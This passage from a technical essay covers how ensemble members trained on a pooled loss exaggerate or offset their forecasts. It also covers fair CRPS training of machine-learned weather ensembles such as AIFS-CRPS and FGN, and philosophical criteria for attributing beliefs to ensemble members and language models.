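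Özdogan and colleagues used one network to process each trial in a group separately, then averaged the resulting logits and scored only the average. Each trial thus acts as a member of a logarithmic pool with λ = 1. They compared this method with averaging the signals before they enter the network, and with training the network on single trials and averaging its probabilities afterwards. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

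| Task | Trials per group | Signals averaged | Probabilities averaged after training | Logits averaged during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 speech sounds | 10 | 0.176 | 0.076 | 0.241 |
| 39 speech sounds | 100 | 0.565 | 0.113 | 0.641 |
| Voiced or unvoiced sound | 10 | 0.780 | 0.508 | 0.794 |
| Ten common words | 10 | 0.544 | 0.400 | 0.564 |
| 39 speech sounds, second dataset | 10 | 0.213 | 0.079 | 0.240 |
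| Voiced or unvoiced, second dataset | 10 | 0.790 | 0.524 | 0.791 |
| Imagined digits | 10 | 0.432 | 0.526 | 0.418 |

Joint training came first in six of the seven settings, and its largest lead was 0.641 against 0.113. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of joint training, because joint training averages logits while the other method averages probabilities. None of the six methods in the study averages the logits of a network trained on single trials. The score of 0.113 was also low because the network trained on single trials effectively predicted only the four most common sounds, whatever the group.

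This failure can occur even when each forecast is correct. Suppose a rare sound makes up 10% of cases, and each recording is twice as likely if the rare sound was played. The correct forecast from one recording is then 18%. Averaging a hundred such forecasts still gives 18%, whether the pool averages probabilities or logits, so it chooses the common sound. But a hundred independent recordings of this kind would together make the rare sound almost certain.

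Joint training can correct this by making each trial's output more extreme. Let ℓ be the log-odds of a yes-or-no event before any recording, and let *e*ᵢ be the amount by which trial *i* alone should change them. If the recordings are independent given the event, the correct combined log-odds are ℓ plus the sum of all *M* changes. An average of the reports reaches this value if each trial reports

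$$\ell+M\,e_i,$$

instead of the honest ℓ + *e*ᵢ. With ten trials and even odds at the start, a trial that justifies a forecast of 0.55 should therefore report 0.88.

The trained networks came close to this pattern. Özdogan and colleagues measured how far the highest logit for a single trial lies above the average logit. Joint training in groups of ten made this distance about 5 times as large as single-trial training did for voicing, 10 times for imagined digits and 12 times for common words. They attribute the increase to the gradient, because a trial that the network already classifies correctly still affects training as long as the group's average is wrong.

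The exception was the imagined-digits task, where averaging probabilities after training reached 0.526 and joint training reached 0.418. This was the only task without heard speech, and it had only 10,000 training trials, but the study does not establish whether either fact explains the reversal.

### The objection to learner collusion

Özdogan and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on learner collusion as an explanation for the failures of joint training. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity implies that if members move in opposite directions and leave the pool unchanged, their mean loss and their spread rise by the same amount. The ensemble's loss stays the same, so minimizing it does not favor the extra spread.

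They instead describe independent training as the method that adds a constraint, because it penalises differences among the members' forecasts even when their average is right. They suspect that joint training failed in earlier studies because of the kinds of solutions deep ensembles tend to learn, or the shape of the loss in those tasks.

The objection is right about the incentive, because at λ = 1 the loss does not change when cancelling offsets grow. It is therefore misleading to say that the members inflate their spread to lower the loss. Jeffares and colleagues derive the same result in an appendix, where any set of offsets with the right average minimises the joint loss. Large offsets still appeared in their experiments. A more cautious account of learner collusion, compatible with the objection, is that random starting weights and noisy training steps create offsets that joint training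 does nothing to remove.

The success on brain recordings is also weaker evidence against learner collusion than it appears, because one network processes every trial. This is an inference from the study's design, and it assumes that training mixes the trials into many different groups. As in the earlier case of private signals, offsets that cancel in every combination of trials must be constant. A shared network gives every trial the same constant, so the offsets cancel only if that constant is zero.

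Two separate networks can acquire offsets of +0.3 and −0.3, but a shared network cannot, because it processes every trial with the same weights and a trial has no fixed position in the group. Learner collusion therefore cannot arise in the brain-decoding method. The method still produces the exaggeration that comes from combining private signals, which improves the pool. A closer test of learner collusion would train a separate network for each position in the group and compare the results.

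### Accuracy and the members' own calibration

The studies from 2020 to 2023 mostly measured the pool's accuracy, the spread among members and the effect of removing members. Abe et al. also measured calibration error, which followed much the same trends as accuracy in their ensembles. Webb et al. and Jeffares et al. measured the error or loss of individual members, which generally rose near λ = 1. But a member's loss reflects both poor calibration and missing information.

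For example, the overconfident member described earlier outputs 0.9 and 0.1 when it should output 0.7 and 0.3. Its log loss is higher than that of a member that always outputs 0.5, although only the overconfident member has any information about the event. A steep rise in the members' average loss could therefore mean either that they have lost their information or only that their outputs need recalibrating.

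Özdogan and colleagues measured the calibration of single trials. In the table, "joint" means that training averaged the logits, and "separate" that the network trained on single trials. Calibration error is on a scale from 0 to 1 here, not in percentage points. The group figures are for ten trials.

| Task | Single-trial accuracy, joint | Single-trial accuracy, separate | Single-trial calibration error, joint | Single-trial calibration error, separate | Group calibration error, joint | Group calibration error, separate |
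|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined digits | 0.196 | 0.245 | 0.715 | 0.156 | 0.364 | 0.285 |
| Speech sounds | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.899 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.124 |
| Voicing | 0.600 | 0.553 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.185 |
| Common words | 0.272 | 0.308 | 0.626 | 0.047 | 0.162 | 0.272 |

Joint training made single-trial forecasts much worse calibrated in all four tasks, while group forecasts became better calibrated in three. For imagined digits, average confidence on a single trial was 0.911 but accuracy was only 0.196, a difference of 0.715. The figure of 0.899 for speech sounds is doubtful because, with accuracy that low, it would require an average confidence of about 0.9, but the study reports 0.663.

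Single-trial accuracy depends only on which class has the highest output, so dividing all the logits by the same number cannot change it. This accuracy was slightly higher under joint training for speech sounds and voicing, which suggests that these outputs kept their information despite their poor calibration. It was lower for digits and words, so some information may have been lost in those tasks. If the classes are equally common and joint training only multiplies the evidence by the group size, dividing the single-trial logits by ten should restore calibration. Any remaining calibration error would have another cause, such as overfitting.

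## Ensembles whose members are trained to be samples

Joint training on the pool's error leaves members free to differ in ways that cancel out when their forecasts are pooled. Weather forecasters need the differences to reflect the real uncertainty, because users read probabilities from the whole ensemble. Each member is one complete possible future, and if 15 of 50 members show rain in Paris tomorrow, the forecast chance of rain is 30%. The members should therefore behave like random samples from the distribution of possible outcomes. Several research groups now train neural networks to produce such members, using a loss that includes the distances between them.

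### The continuous ranked probability score

The usual loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For members *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and an outcome *y*, it is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|.$$

The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome. The second, which is subtracted, is half the average distance between members, so members that are far apart lower the loss.

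The CRPS and squared error are both what Krüger calls kernel scores. They share this form and differ only in how they measure distance. If squared distances replace the absolute ones, the second term becomes the spread, and by Krogh and Vedelsby's identity the whole expression becomes the squared error of the pool. This is the loss used in joint training, and it depends only on the members' mean. With absolute distances, the score also depends on how the members are distributed around the mean.

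Another way to calculate the CRPS shows why. The share of members at or below any threshold is a forecast of the probability that the outcome will be at or below it. The CRPS is the Brier score of that forecast, integrated over all thresholds. Suppose two members forecast 18 and 22 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 21. At every threshold between 18 and 22, the forecast probability is one half and the Brier score is 0.25, which adds up to 1 over the 4 degrees. The formula above gives the same result, because the average distance from the outcome is 2 and the second term is 1.

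### Two fixed members

Suppose an engineer trains two separate networks with this loss, and each outputs one temperature for each input. Their combined forecast of the probability that the temperature falls below a given threshold can only be 0, one half or 1. The Brier score is best when the forecast is whichever of these is nearest to the true probability. That value is 0 where the true probability is below 25%, one half between 25% and 75%, and 1 above that. The lower member therefore does best by predicting the 25th percentile of the outcome, and the upper member by predicting the 75th.

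Neither member outputs a best estimate. Each has a role, and the loss does not depend on which member takes which role. The starting weights may decide the assignment, and the roles could be reversed on another input. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014), cites Bröcker's general result that the *i*th of *M* members belongs at the quantile (*i* − ½)/*M*. Ten members would therefore be at the 5th, 15th and so on up to the 95th percentile.

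Quantiles are not random samples, and the formula also treats real samples unfairly. Its second term includes the distance of each member from itself, which is always zero, so it underestimates the distance between independent draws. The fair CRPS corrects this by dividing by 2*M*(*M* − 1) instead of 2*M*². For two members it reduces to

$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\big),$$

which is the distance from the outcome to the interval between the members. With members at 18 and 22, an outcome of 21 costs nothing and an outcome of 25 costs 3. The ordinary CRPS adds a quarter of the interval's width to this.

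Under the fair score, two fixed members can therefore lower their expected loss by moving apart, as long as some outcomes fall outside the interval between them. If the outcome is unbounded, they can keep doing this without limit. The table gives the expected scores when the outcome has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Two members | Ordinary CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
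| Both at the median | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fixed at the 25th and 75th percentiles | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Fixed at −2 and 2 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Independent draws, standard deviation 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Independent draws, standard deviation 1 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Independent draws, standard deviation 2 | 1.22 | 0.66 |

Among the three pairs of independent draws, the fair score is best for those from the true distribution. The ordinary score is best for draws with a standard deviation of 0.38, which is Ferro's figure for two members. He gives 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight. But fixed members score better than draws from the true distribution under both scores. According to Ferro, no scoring rule can avoid this. The expected score depends only on the members' values, so some fixed set of values always does at least as well as a random sample. A fair score is best for the true distribution only when the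 ensembles being compared are all random samples.

### One network with independent noise

Engineers meet this condition by using one network for all members and feeding it the same weather data with a different random noise vector for each member. Any two members then share the same weights, and nothing in their noise vectors would let one always be the lower of the two.

If *X* and *X*′ are two independent outputs for the same input, the expected fair score for an outcome *y* is

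$$E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

which is the CRPS of the network's whole distribution of outputs. This score is strictly proper, so at the ideal minimum the network's outputs have the same distribution as the outcome. The earlier guarantee for a single probabilistic classifier applies again, but to the network's distribution and not to any one member.

Exchangeability is necessary for this but not sufficient. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two members outputs −2 and which outputs 2. Neither member has a fixed role, so they are exchangeable, but their fair score is still 0.02. The noise vectors must also be independent, so that once the input is known, one member's output doesn't help predict another's.

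Ferro shows that no useful score is fair for all exchangeable ensembles. For yes-or-no members with a constant correlation *c* between them, the Brier score has a fair version, but the usual correction for ensemble size *M* has to be multiplied by 1 + *cM*/(1 − *c*). With ten members and a correlation of 0.2, this is 3.5 times the usual correction. Whoever computes the score has to know the correlation in advance, because estimating it from the ensemble under evaluation makes the score unfair.

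Another practical weakness of the fair score is that if every member but one equals the outcome exactly, the last member can take any value without changing the score. Lang, Alexe and colleagues point out in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) that this is more likely when networks train with low-precision numbers. They address it with an almost fair CRPS, which gives the fair score a weight of 0.95 and the ordinary score a weight of 0.05.

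Under this blend, two fixed members would stop moving apart at the 1.25th and 98.75th percentiles. For independent draws, however, the blend slightly favors too little spread. If the outcome is normally distributed, the best standard deviation is about 95% of the true one with two members in training and 98% with four.

### Why a good sample is a poor forecast

A member that is a perfect sample has twice the squared error of the ideal forecast. Given the input, let the outcome have mean μ and variance σ². Always forecasting μ gives an expected squared error of σ². A sample also varies around μ with variance σ², independently of the outcome, so the two variances add up:

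$$E(X-y)^2=\sigma^2+\sigma^2=2\sigma^2.$$

The same holds for yes-or-no events. If an event has a probability of 25%, a forecaster who states 0.25 has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. A member that shows the event in a random quarter of cases scores 0.375. Ferro uses this case to show that a member that never shows the event does better, with a score of 0.25. No adjustment to the score can fix this for a single member, because Ferro finds that fair scores for one-member ensembles are trivial: any distribution with the right set of possible values does equally well.

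Training that rewards one member's accuracy will therefore tend to ruin the sample. *AlignPre* (2026) gives an example from short-range rain forecasting with ensembles of four. Fine-tuning for forecast skill, without a term that anchored the model, raised the skill of single members. But their standard deviation fell by 87.7%, the ensemble's fair CRPS worsened from 5.5 to 7.5, and the rain fields became blurred.

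The mean of *M* perfect samples has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/*M*), because averaging reduces the members' variance but not the outcome's. The members' spread averages σ²(1 − 1/*M*). These sum to 2σ², as Krogh and Vedelsby's identity requires. With 50 members, the mean's squared error is 1.02σ² and the spread is 0.98σ², so the members are about as far from their mean as the outcome is.

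This gives forecasters a simple check. Meteorologists calculate the spread with *M* − 1 in place of *M*, so that it averages σ², and divide its square root by the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) multiplies this ratio by √((*M* + 1)/*M*) to correct for ensemble size, which is a factor of 1.22 for two members and 1.01 for fifty. The corrected ratio should be 1. A lower ratio means the ensemble is overconfident, and a higher one means it is underconfident.

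*Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (2026) defines the ratio differently, as the average distance between two members divided by a member's average distance from the outcome. This ratio is also 1 for perfect samples, because the outcome is then like one more member. But values other than 1 can't be compared directly between the two definitions.

A ratio of 1 is necessary for calibration but does not guarantee it, as *Predict-Project-Renoise* notes. Suppose the outcome's standard deviation is 1 on calm days and 3 on stormy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. An ensemble with the right mean and a standard deviation of 2.24 every day has a ratio of 1 over the whole record, because 2.24² is about 5, the average of the two variances, 1 and 9. But the ensemble is much too wide on calm days and too narrow on stormy ones.

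Another common check is the rank histogram. Forecasters sort the members for each case and count how often the outcome falls at each position among them. If the outcome behaves like one more member, all positions are equally common. In the example, the outcome would fall near the middle too often on calm days and outside the ensemble too often on stormy days.

### Weather systems trained this way

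AIFS-CRPS, developed at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), was one of the first global systems of this kind to rely entirely on machine learning. Lang and colleagues trained one network with 229 million parameters on ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from 1979 to 2017. Each training step used four members for the version with a resolution of about one degree and two for the quarter-degree version. All members started from the same weather, but each received its own noise at every step. The network first learned to forecast six hours ahead, and later training stages fed its forecasts back into it to reach 72 hours.

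Training with two members is enough because the fair score is unbiased for any ensemble of at least two independent draws. Once trained, the network can generate as many members as users need. Lang and colleagues compared 50 members with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble for February to September 2024. The network's scores were 5–20% better for most variables above the surface, though its forecasts for the stratosphere could be worse.

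Outside the tropics, however, the spread among members was too large for a range of variables, especially geopotential at 500 hPa, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up. For this variable, the spread matched the error less well than in the physics-based ensemble. The almost fair loss slightly favours too little spread, so it cannot explain this excess.

Lang and colleagues suspect that the starting conditions caused the mismatch between spread and error. All members began from the same state in training, but in the tests they began from the different states that ECMWF prepares for its physics-based ensemble. Those states include perturbations added to give that ensemble enough spread. The network's mean forecast had a smaller error, so its ensemble probably did not need these perturbations. Initial tests with a revised amplitude improved the match. Training with a fair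 score therefore calibrates the members only for the kind of input the network was trained on.

ECMWF put the system into operation as AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025, with 51 forecasts in each run (ECMWF 2025). One of the 51 is the control, which in a physics-based ensemble is the run without perturbations. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* says that this control is not truly unperturbed, because the network always generates its forecasts probabilistically. The ensemble mean is therefore a more suitable best estimate than the control.

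Google DeepMind's Functional Generative Networks (FGN) combine this kind of training with the older method of training separate networks. Alet, Price and colleagues trained four models from different starting weights (*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, 2025). Each model has about 180 million parameters and was trained by scoring pairs of its own samples with the fair CRPS. Each sample depends on a noise vector of 32 numbers, which affects the whole globe. The researchers intend the noise to represent unpredictable weather, and the differences between models to represent uncertainty about the model itself due to limited data.

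In tests on the weather of 2023, each of the four models supplied 14 of the 56 members. FGN's CRPS was on average 6.5% lower than that of GenCast, DeepMind's previous system, and it was lower for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time. Its ratio of spread to error was close to 1 at all lead times up to 15 days.

No training step compared members from different models, so the loss did not adjust the differences between models. Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem implies that if each model's distribution were calibrated and the models differed, their linear pool would be too wide. The good ratio for all 56 members therefore suggests that the individual models were slightly overconfident or barely differed.

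The equal quotas also break the independence that the fair score requires. Two randomly chosen members of the 56 come from the same model 23.6% of the time, compared with 25% if each member's model were chosen at random. Alet and colleagues therefore used the ordinary formulas in their evaluation, which hardly differ from the fair ones with 56 members.

More recent results also vary. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) tested nine-member forecasts for 2020. The ratio was within 4% of 1 for every variable from the third day onwards, and between 0.97 and 1.00 on the fifth day. But according to the paper, training on an ensemble score does not automatically calibrate a model. In *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes an NVIDIA system, the rank histogram for 50 members shows too much spread six hours ahead.

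*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares two ways of training a model for regional forecasts. One version used diffusion, which generates a forecast by removing noise in many small steps. The other was trained on the CRPS and followed the FGN design, with two training members and a 32-number noise vector. In ten-member ensembles, the diffusion version had too little spread for many variables and lead times, while the CRPS version came much closer to the right amount. The paper does not conclude that the CRPS version is better overall, since calibration was only one of the paper's goals.

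### Rare events

The CRPS gives little incentive to get rare events right. Suppose the temperature exceeds some threshold with a probability of 0.1%. If no ensemble member ever exceeds it, the expected Brier score at that threshold is only 0.001², or one millionth, worse than for a forecast of the true probability. The CRPS is still strictly proper, but with limited data such a small difference is easily lost among larger errors.

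Even perfect samples contain little information about events this rare. If the true probability is 0.1%, there is a 95% chance that none of an ensemble's 50 members will show the event, and users will read a probability of zero. If one member shows it, they will read 2%, twenty times too high. More members would help, and these networks can produce them with little computation.

Alet and colleagues tested forecasts of temperatures and winds above the 99.99th percentile for the place and time of year. They measured how much a user would save by using the forecast to decide whether to prepare. FGN matched GenCast for temperature and did better for wind. This shows that FGN's forecasts of extremes were at least as useful as GenCast's by this measure, but not that its stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies.

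### Weather in several places at once

Both AIFS-CRPS and FGN calculate the loss separately for each place and variable and then average the results. This loss measures whether the members have the right distribution at each place, but not whether they combine the weather in different places correctly. Suppose two neighbouring towns always have the same weather, and it rains on half of all days. An ensemble in which a separate coin toss sets each town's weather gets the best possible score for both towns, but it gives a 25% probability of rain in both at once, when the true probability is 50%.

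*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) demonstrated the problem with sine waves that had random starting points. At any single place, such a wave has the same distribution of values whatever its wavelength. The fair CRPS was therefore the same for members with the right wavelength and members with a wrong one. Scoring the coarse, medium and fine parts of each wave separately gave the right wavelength the best score.

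A version of this error occurred in AIFS-CRPS, whose forecast fields contained more small-scale variation than the actual weather. Using a loss that scored coarse and fine scales separately in the later stages of training made the fields more realistic and left the usual forecast scores almost unchanged. ECMWF introduced a loss of this kind in the second version of AIFS ENS on 12 May 2026.

FGN seems to handle the problem mainly through its architecture. Its 32 noise numbers determine a forecast of 87 million values, so the members cannot vary independently from place to place. Alet and colleagues speculate that modelling the connections between places is then the easiest way to reduce all the separate losses at once. In their tests, FGN beat GenCast by an average of 8.7% on regional averages and 7.5% on regional maxima, both of which depend on these connections. FGN also produced faint honeycomb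 patterns in some humidity forecasts, perhaps because having so few noise numbers forces some places to vary together when they should not.

An ensemble can also have the right spread in every place and far too much in the global average. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes this in ensembles made by randomly changing the weights of networks trained to give a single forecast. Each member had a nearly constant offset across the map. These offsets added little to the spread at a single place, where local differences were large, but they remained when the local differences averaged out. In one model, changing all the weights gave a spread-to-error ratio of about 3 for the spatial mean after ten days.

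A more direct remedy is the energy score, which scores the whole map at once by replacing the absolute difference in the CRPS with the distance between two entire fields. It is strictly proper for the joint distribution, so the coin-toss ensemble for the two towns would no longer get the best score. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared the energy score with the almost fair CRPS in a one-degree version of AIFS-CRPS, using eight-member forecasts for 2022. They also tested a score for small neighbourhoods. Because this score can miss connections between distant places, they added a small share of the global energy score.

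The three versions had broadly similar skill, with only small differences outside the tropics. In the tropics, the version using the neighbourhood score did somewhat better than the one using the CRPS, and the version using the global energy score did somewhat worse.

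## Whether a belief can still be attributed to a member

A member may have a belief even if its output differs from the probability that its input supports. People often say things they do not think, and philosophers have several ways of inferring a person's beliefs from that person's behavior. These methods give different results for the three kinds of member described so far: members with a shared input, which can differ by arbitrary offsets that cancel out; members with private signals, which can learn to exaggerate by a fixed factor; and members of some weather ensembles, which are random samples.

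### Belief as readiness to bet

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, two founders of the subjective theory of probability, measured degrees of belief by the bets that people accept. Someone who would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains has a degree of belief of 0.7 in rain. If her prices violate the laws of probability, a bookmaker can choose a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which she loses whatever happens.

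A jointly trained member can be open to a Dutch book even when the pool is not. Suppose two networks each output probabilities for rain and for precipitation of any kind, and the correct values are 0.4 and 0.5. The first network outputs 0.6 and 0.5, and the second outputs 0.2 and 0.5, so averaging them in a linear pool gives the correct values. But the first network gives rain a higher probability than precipitation, which includes rain. Someone betting at its probabilities could buy a $1 ticket on rain for 60 cents and sell one on precipitation for 50 cents, and would lose at least 10 cents in any weather.

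In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with one that treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. De Finetti's position is more disputed. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that he used bets to measure opinions that already existed, not to define them. For example, de Finetti worried that a bookmaker creates a kind of game in which people have reasons to hide their real probabilities, which would make no sense if the bets defined those probabilities.

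Joint training creates a similar difficulty, because a member's best report depends on what the others report. With two members and a linear pool, the earlier formula becomes *r* = 2*b* − *a*, where *b* is the probability that the member's input supports and *a* is the other member's expected report. An output of 0.7 could therefore come from a *b* of 0.6 if *a* is 0.5, from 0.7 if *a* is 0.7, or from 0.5 if *a* is 0.3.

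An observer who knows the whole ensemble can solve the formula for *b* to get (*r* + *a*)/2. With private signals, this recovers the probability that the member's own signal supports. With a shared input, *a* is the other member's output, so the result is the pool. The calculation would then attribute a perfect forecast even to a member that always outputs 0.5.

A single sample is a poor basis for a bet, just as it is a poor forecast. If a member shows rain in a random quarter of cases, the 25% chance is a better candidate for a degree of belief than any single sample, but that chance is a property of the network that generates the samples.

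Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, avoid the problem of measurement by treating a model's distribution as an agent's belief from the start. They calculate expected loss under that belief, so with a strictly proper score the agent does best by reporting it. But this is true of any distribution, including an inaccurate one. Suppose a member outputs 0.9 for an event with a true probability of 0.7. If 0.9 were correct, its expected Brier score would be 0.09, and reporting 0.7 would raise it to 0.13. Under the true probability, the expected score for reporting 0.9 is 0.25. Alamri and colleagues agree that this consistency does not make a model trustworthy, and their measure includes a separate term for the model's distance from the truth.

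### Interpretation and signals

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson both approached belief by considering how an interpreter attributes it. In Dennett's intentional stance, an interpreter predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its position. The interpreter has reason to attribute those beliefs if the predictions succeed. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), Davidson held that interpreters must start by assuming that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true, because otherwise they could not make sense of her beliefs at all.

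Suppose two members receive the same input and output 0.9 and 0.5 for an event with a true probability of 0.7. A charitable interpreter might say that the first member believes 0.7 and is compensating for the second. A person with that belief and goal would switch to 0.7 if an honest partner replaced the second member. But the first member's weights are fixed after training, so it would still output 0.9, and the interpreter's prediction would be wrong.

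Exaggerated reports have the same problem. With two noisy measurements, each member learns to report 2*s*/3. If its partner always reported 0, the best report would be *s*, but the member would keep reporting 2*s*/3 until retrained. The intentional stance therefore describes the training process better than the finished member. The stance works better for an independently trained member, because we can read its output as a belief without assuming anything about its partners.

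David Lewis's account of signals does not require the sender to be sincere. His book *Convention* (1969) discusses the lanterns meant to signal to Paul Revere how the British were coming, one if by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well if the sender and receiver had both used it.

A fixed exaggeration works like such a code. In the ensemble of two, an output of 1 always corresponds to an honest forecast of 0.75, and in an ensemble of ten it always corresponds to 0.55. Offsets that vary from input to input do not form a code, because the same output can accompany different true probabilities.

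But something can send a meaningful signal without having a belief. A fuel gauge's needle can mean that the tank is nearly empty, and few people would say the gauge believes it. Lewis also defined conventions partly by what people expect and prefer, so his account presupposes beliefs and cannot show that a network has any.

### What a translation shows

The fixed translation in the information test reconstructs a member's code by giving the frequency of the event after each output:

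$$g(r)=E[y\mid r].$$

Every member has such a translation, so its existence is not evidence of belief. It may not even contain information about the event, as in these four equally common groups of cases:

| True probability | Case number | First member | Second member | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | even | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | odd | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | even | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | odd | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

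The pool is always right, but the first member's output depends only on whether the case number is even. The event happens half the time after either output, so both translate to 0.5. The second member's outputs translate to the correct probabilities, 0.7 for the two high outputs and 0.3 for the two low ones.

A different mix of cases can change the first member's translation even though the pool remains right. If 80% of the cases with a true probability of 0.7 have even numbers, but only 20% of those with 0.3 do, an output of 0.6 translates to 0.62 and an output of 0.4 to 0.38. If the two percentages are swapped, 0.6 translates to 0.38 and 0.4 to 0.62.

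Honest forecasts can also need a new translation when the data change. If a test is right 70% of the time, a positive result supports a probability of 0.70 when the base rate is 50%, but only 0.37 when the base rate is 20%. A change in translation is therefore weak evidence against attributing a belief to the member.

Translating a member's output into a probability gives odd results when the members are samples. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the other half, and the members are perfect samples. It then rains on 82% of the days when a given member shows rain, and on 18% of the days when it does not. Two members with the same weather data can therefore have translations of 82% and 18% on the same day only because they received different noise. Neither is the actual chance of rain, which is 90% or 10%.

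An observer could instead translate the members' outputs in combination. In the table, this would reproduce the pool, but it takes far more data. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated two forecasters who each chose among five probability intervals, giving 25 combinations. One forecaster always knew the true probability. A test that compared forecasts with frequencies for each combination identified this forecaster in 11% of runs with 10,000 cases and 85% of runs with a million.

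Even a perfect translation shows only that the output contains information. The readings of a thermometer also translate into frequencies of frost.

### Criteria for belief in language models

Herrmann and Levinstein set stricter conditions for attributing beliefs to language models. They doubt that bets or scoring rules can elicit these beliefs, since a model cannot receive payment and may not care about money. Because researchers can examine and alter everything inside a model, Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that helps determine the model's output.

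A member could have beliefs even if it is trained for a goal other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selects for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so is useful. A jointly trained member could likewise calculate its own probability for an event to work out its contribution to the pool, even though training does not reward it for outputting that probability.

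They propose four criteria, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the values that researchers decode from the state are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the values roughly obey logic or the laws of probability, and rephrasing a sentence does not change them.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses the state as a belief when it determines its output.

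The first three can also be applied to a member's outputs. In the case of the two noisy measurements, a member does well on all three, because multiplying its report by 0.75 gives the honest forecast for every signal. Members with free offsets can fail all three. The first member in the table fails on accuracy, the network that rates rain as more likely than precipitation fails on coherence, and offsets that vary from input to input prevent uniform decoding.

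A sample can be coherent, since it describes one possible state of the weather, but it changes with the noise even when the evidence stays the same. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people's beliefs usually remain stable until they learn something new. They leave open whether to require the same of language models.

A member's output cannot meet the use criterion, because it is the last step of the member's computation. Only an earlier internal state could meet the criterion.

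### The devil's advocate

Suppose a committee asks one person to argue against a plan. She thinks the plan has a 30% chance of failing, but she says 90% because her colleagues are too optimistic and the committee will average the estimates. She still believes the chance is 30%. By analogy, joint training might change what an ensemble member reports without changing what it believes.

But the devil's advocate can act on her real opinion in other ways, such as investing her own money in the plan, reassuring a friend about it or supporting it in a secret ballot. These actions make sense if she thinks failure unlikely, but are hard to explain if she believes the 90%. A member with one output has no other behavior that a hidden probability could help explain.

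This reply weakens the evidence for a belief more than it weakens the case that the belief exists. A prisoner who can send only one prearranged signal still has her other beliefs. On Berkovitz's reading of de Finetti, opinions exist whether or not anyone can measure them. But the prisoner would act on her beliefs if someone released her. A finished network may have no comparable disposition, because it would need further training to connect its internal states to a new kind of action.

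The member's computation may not contain the honest forecast at all. In the example of the two noisy measurements, a network with a single weight can receive *s*, multiply it by 2/3 and output the result, without ever computing the honest forecast, *s*/2. The devil's advocate, by contrast, has both her own estimate and the number she has decided to say.

### Whether probes can supply the missing evidence

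A probe is a separate model used to decode a network's internal activations, and it could act as a second output channel. But a successful probe is not enough to show that the network has a belief. For the network with a single weight, a probe could recover the honest forecast just by halving *s*, but the probe would then be making the forecast from information in the network.

Probes can also decode the wrong thing. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that they could use a language model's activations to predict whether sentences were true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that these probes failed to generalise to negated sentences, with accuracy on a set of common facts falling from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe that selects for coherence has a similar weakness, because a property such as "most Westerners believe this sentence" can be about as coherent as truth.

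Researchers can change a state that a probe has identified to test whether the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark, for example, altered the activations that seemed to encode truth and checked how this affected a model's answers to true-or-false questions. If performance consistently gets worse, this is evidence that the model was using the state.

Such a test would be informative for the first member in the table. Its early layers might contain the whole input, so a probe could recover the correct probability of 0.3 or 0.7. But the member's output depends only on the case number, so changing the encoded probability would not change the output.

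For a member that exaggerates, the fact that changing its internal estimate would change its output is weak evidence that the estimate is a belief, because changing an intermediate value in almost any calculation changes the result. A second task would provide better evidence. Suppose a member combines several measurements, and an engineer trains it with two output layers for ensembles of different sizes, which call for different degrees of exaggeration. If both outputs depend on the measurements only through one internal estimate, that estimate explains two different actions. It would then play more of the role of a belief, though much less than the beliefs of a person, who can act in many ways.

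### Rational groups and irrational members

Social epistemology, the study of knowledge in groups, offers another way to think about members that perform badly alone. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) argue in *The Independence Thesis* that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational groups.

In their model, scientists repeatedly choose which theory to test and also see the results of their neighbours in a network. A method works in isolation if a lone scientist's chance of choosing the best theory approaches 1. In one example, each scientist prefers a particular theory. At stage *n*, each scientist tests that theory with probability 1/*n* and otherwise tests whichever theory has done best so far. A lone scientist may settle on a worse theory after an early success and never try the best one.

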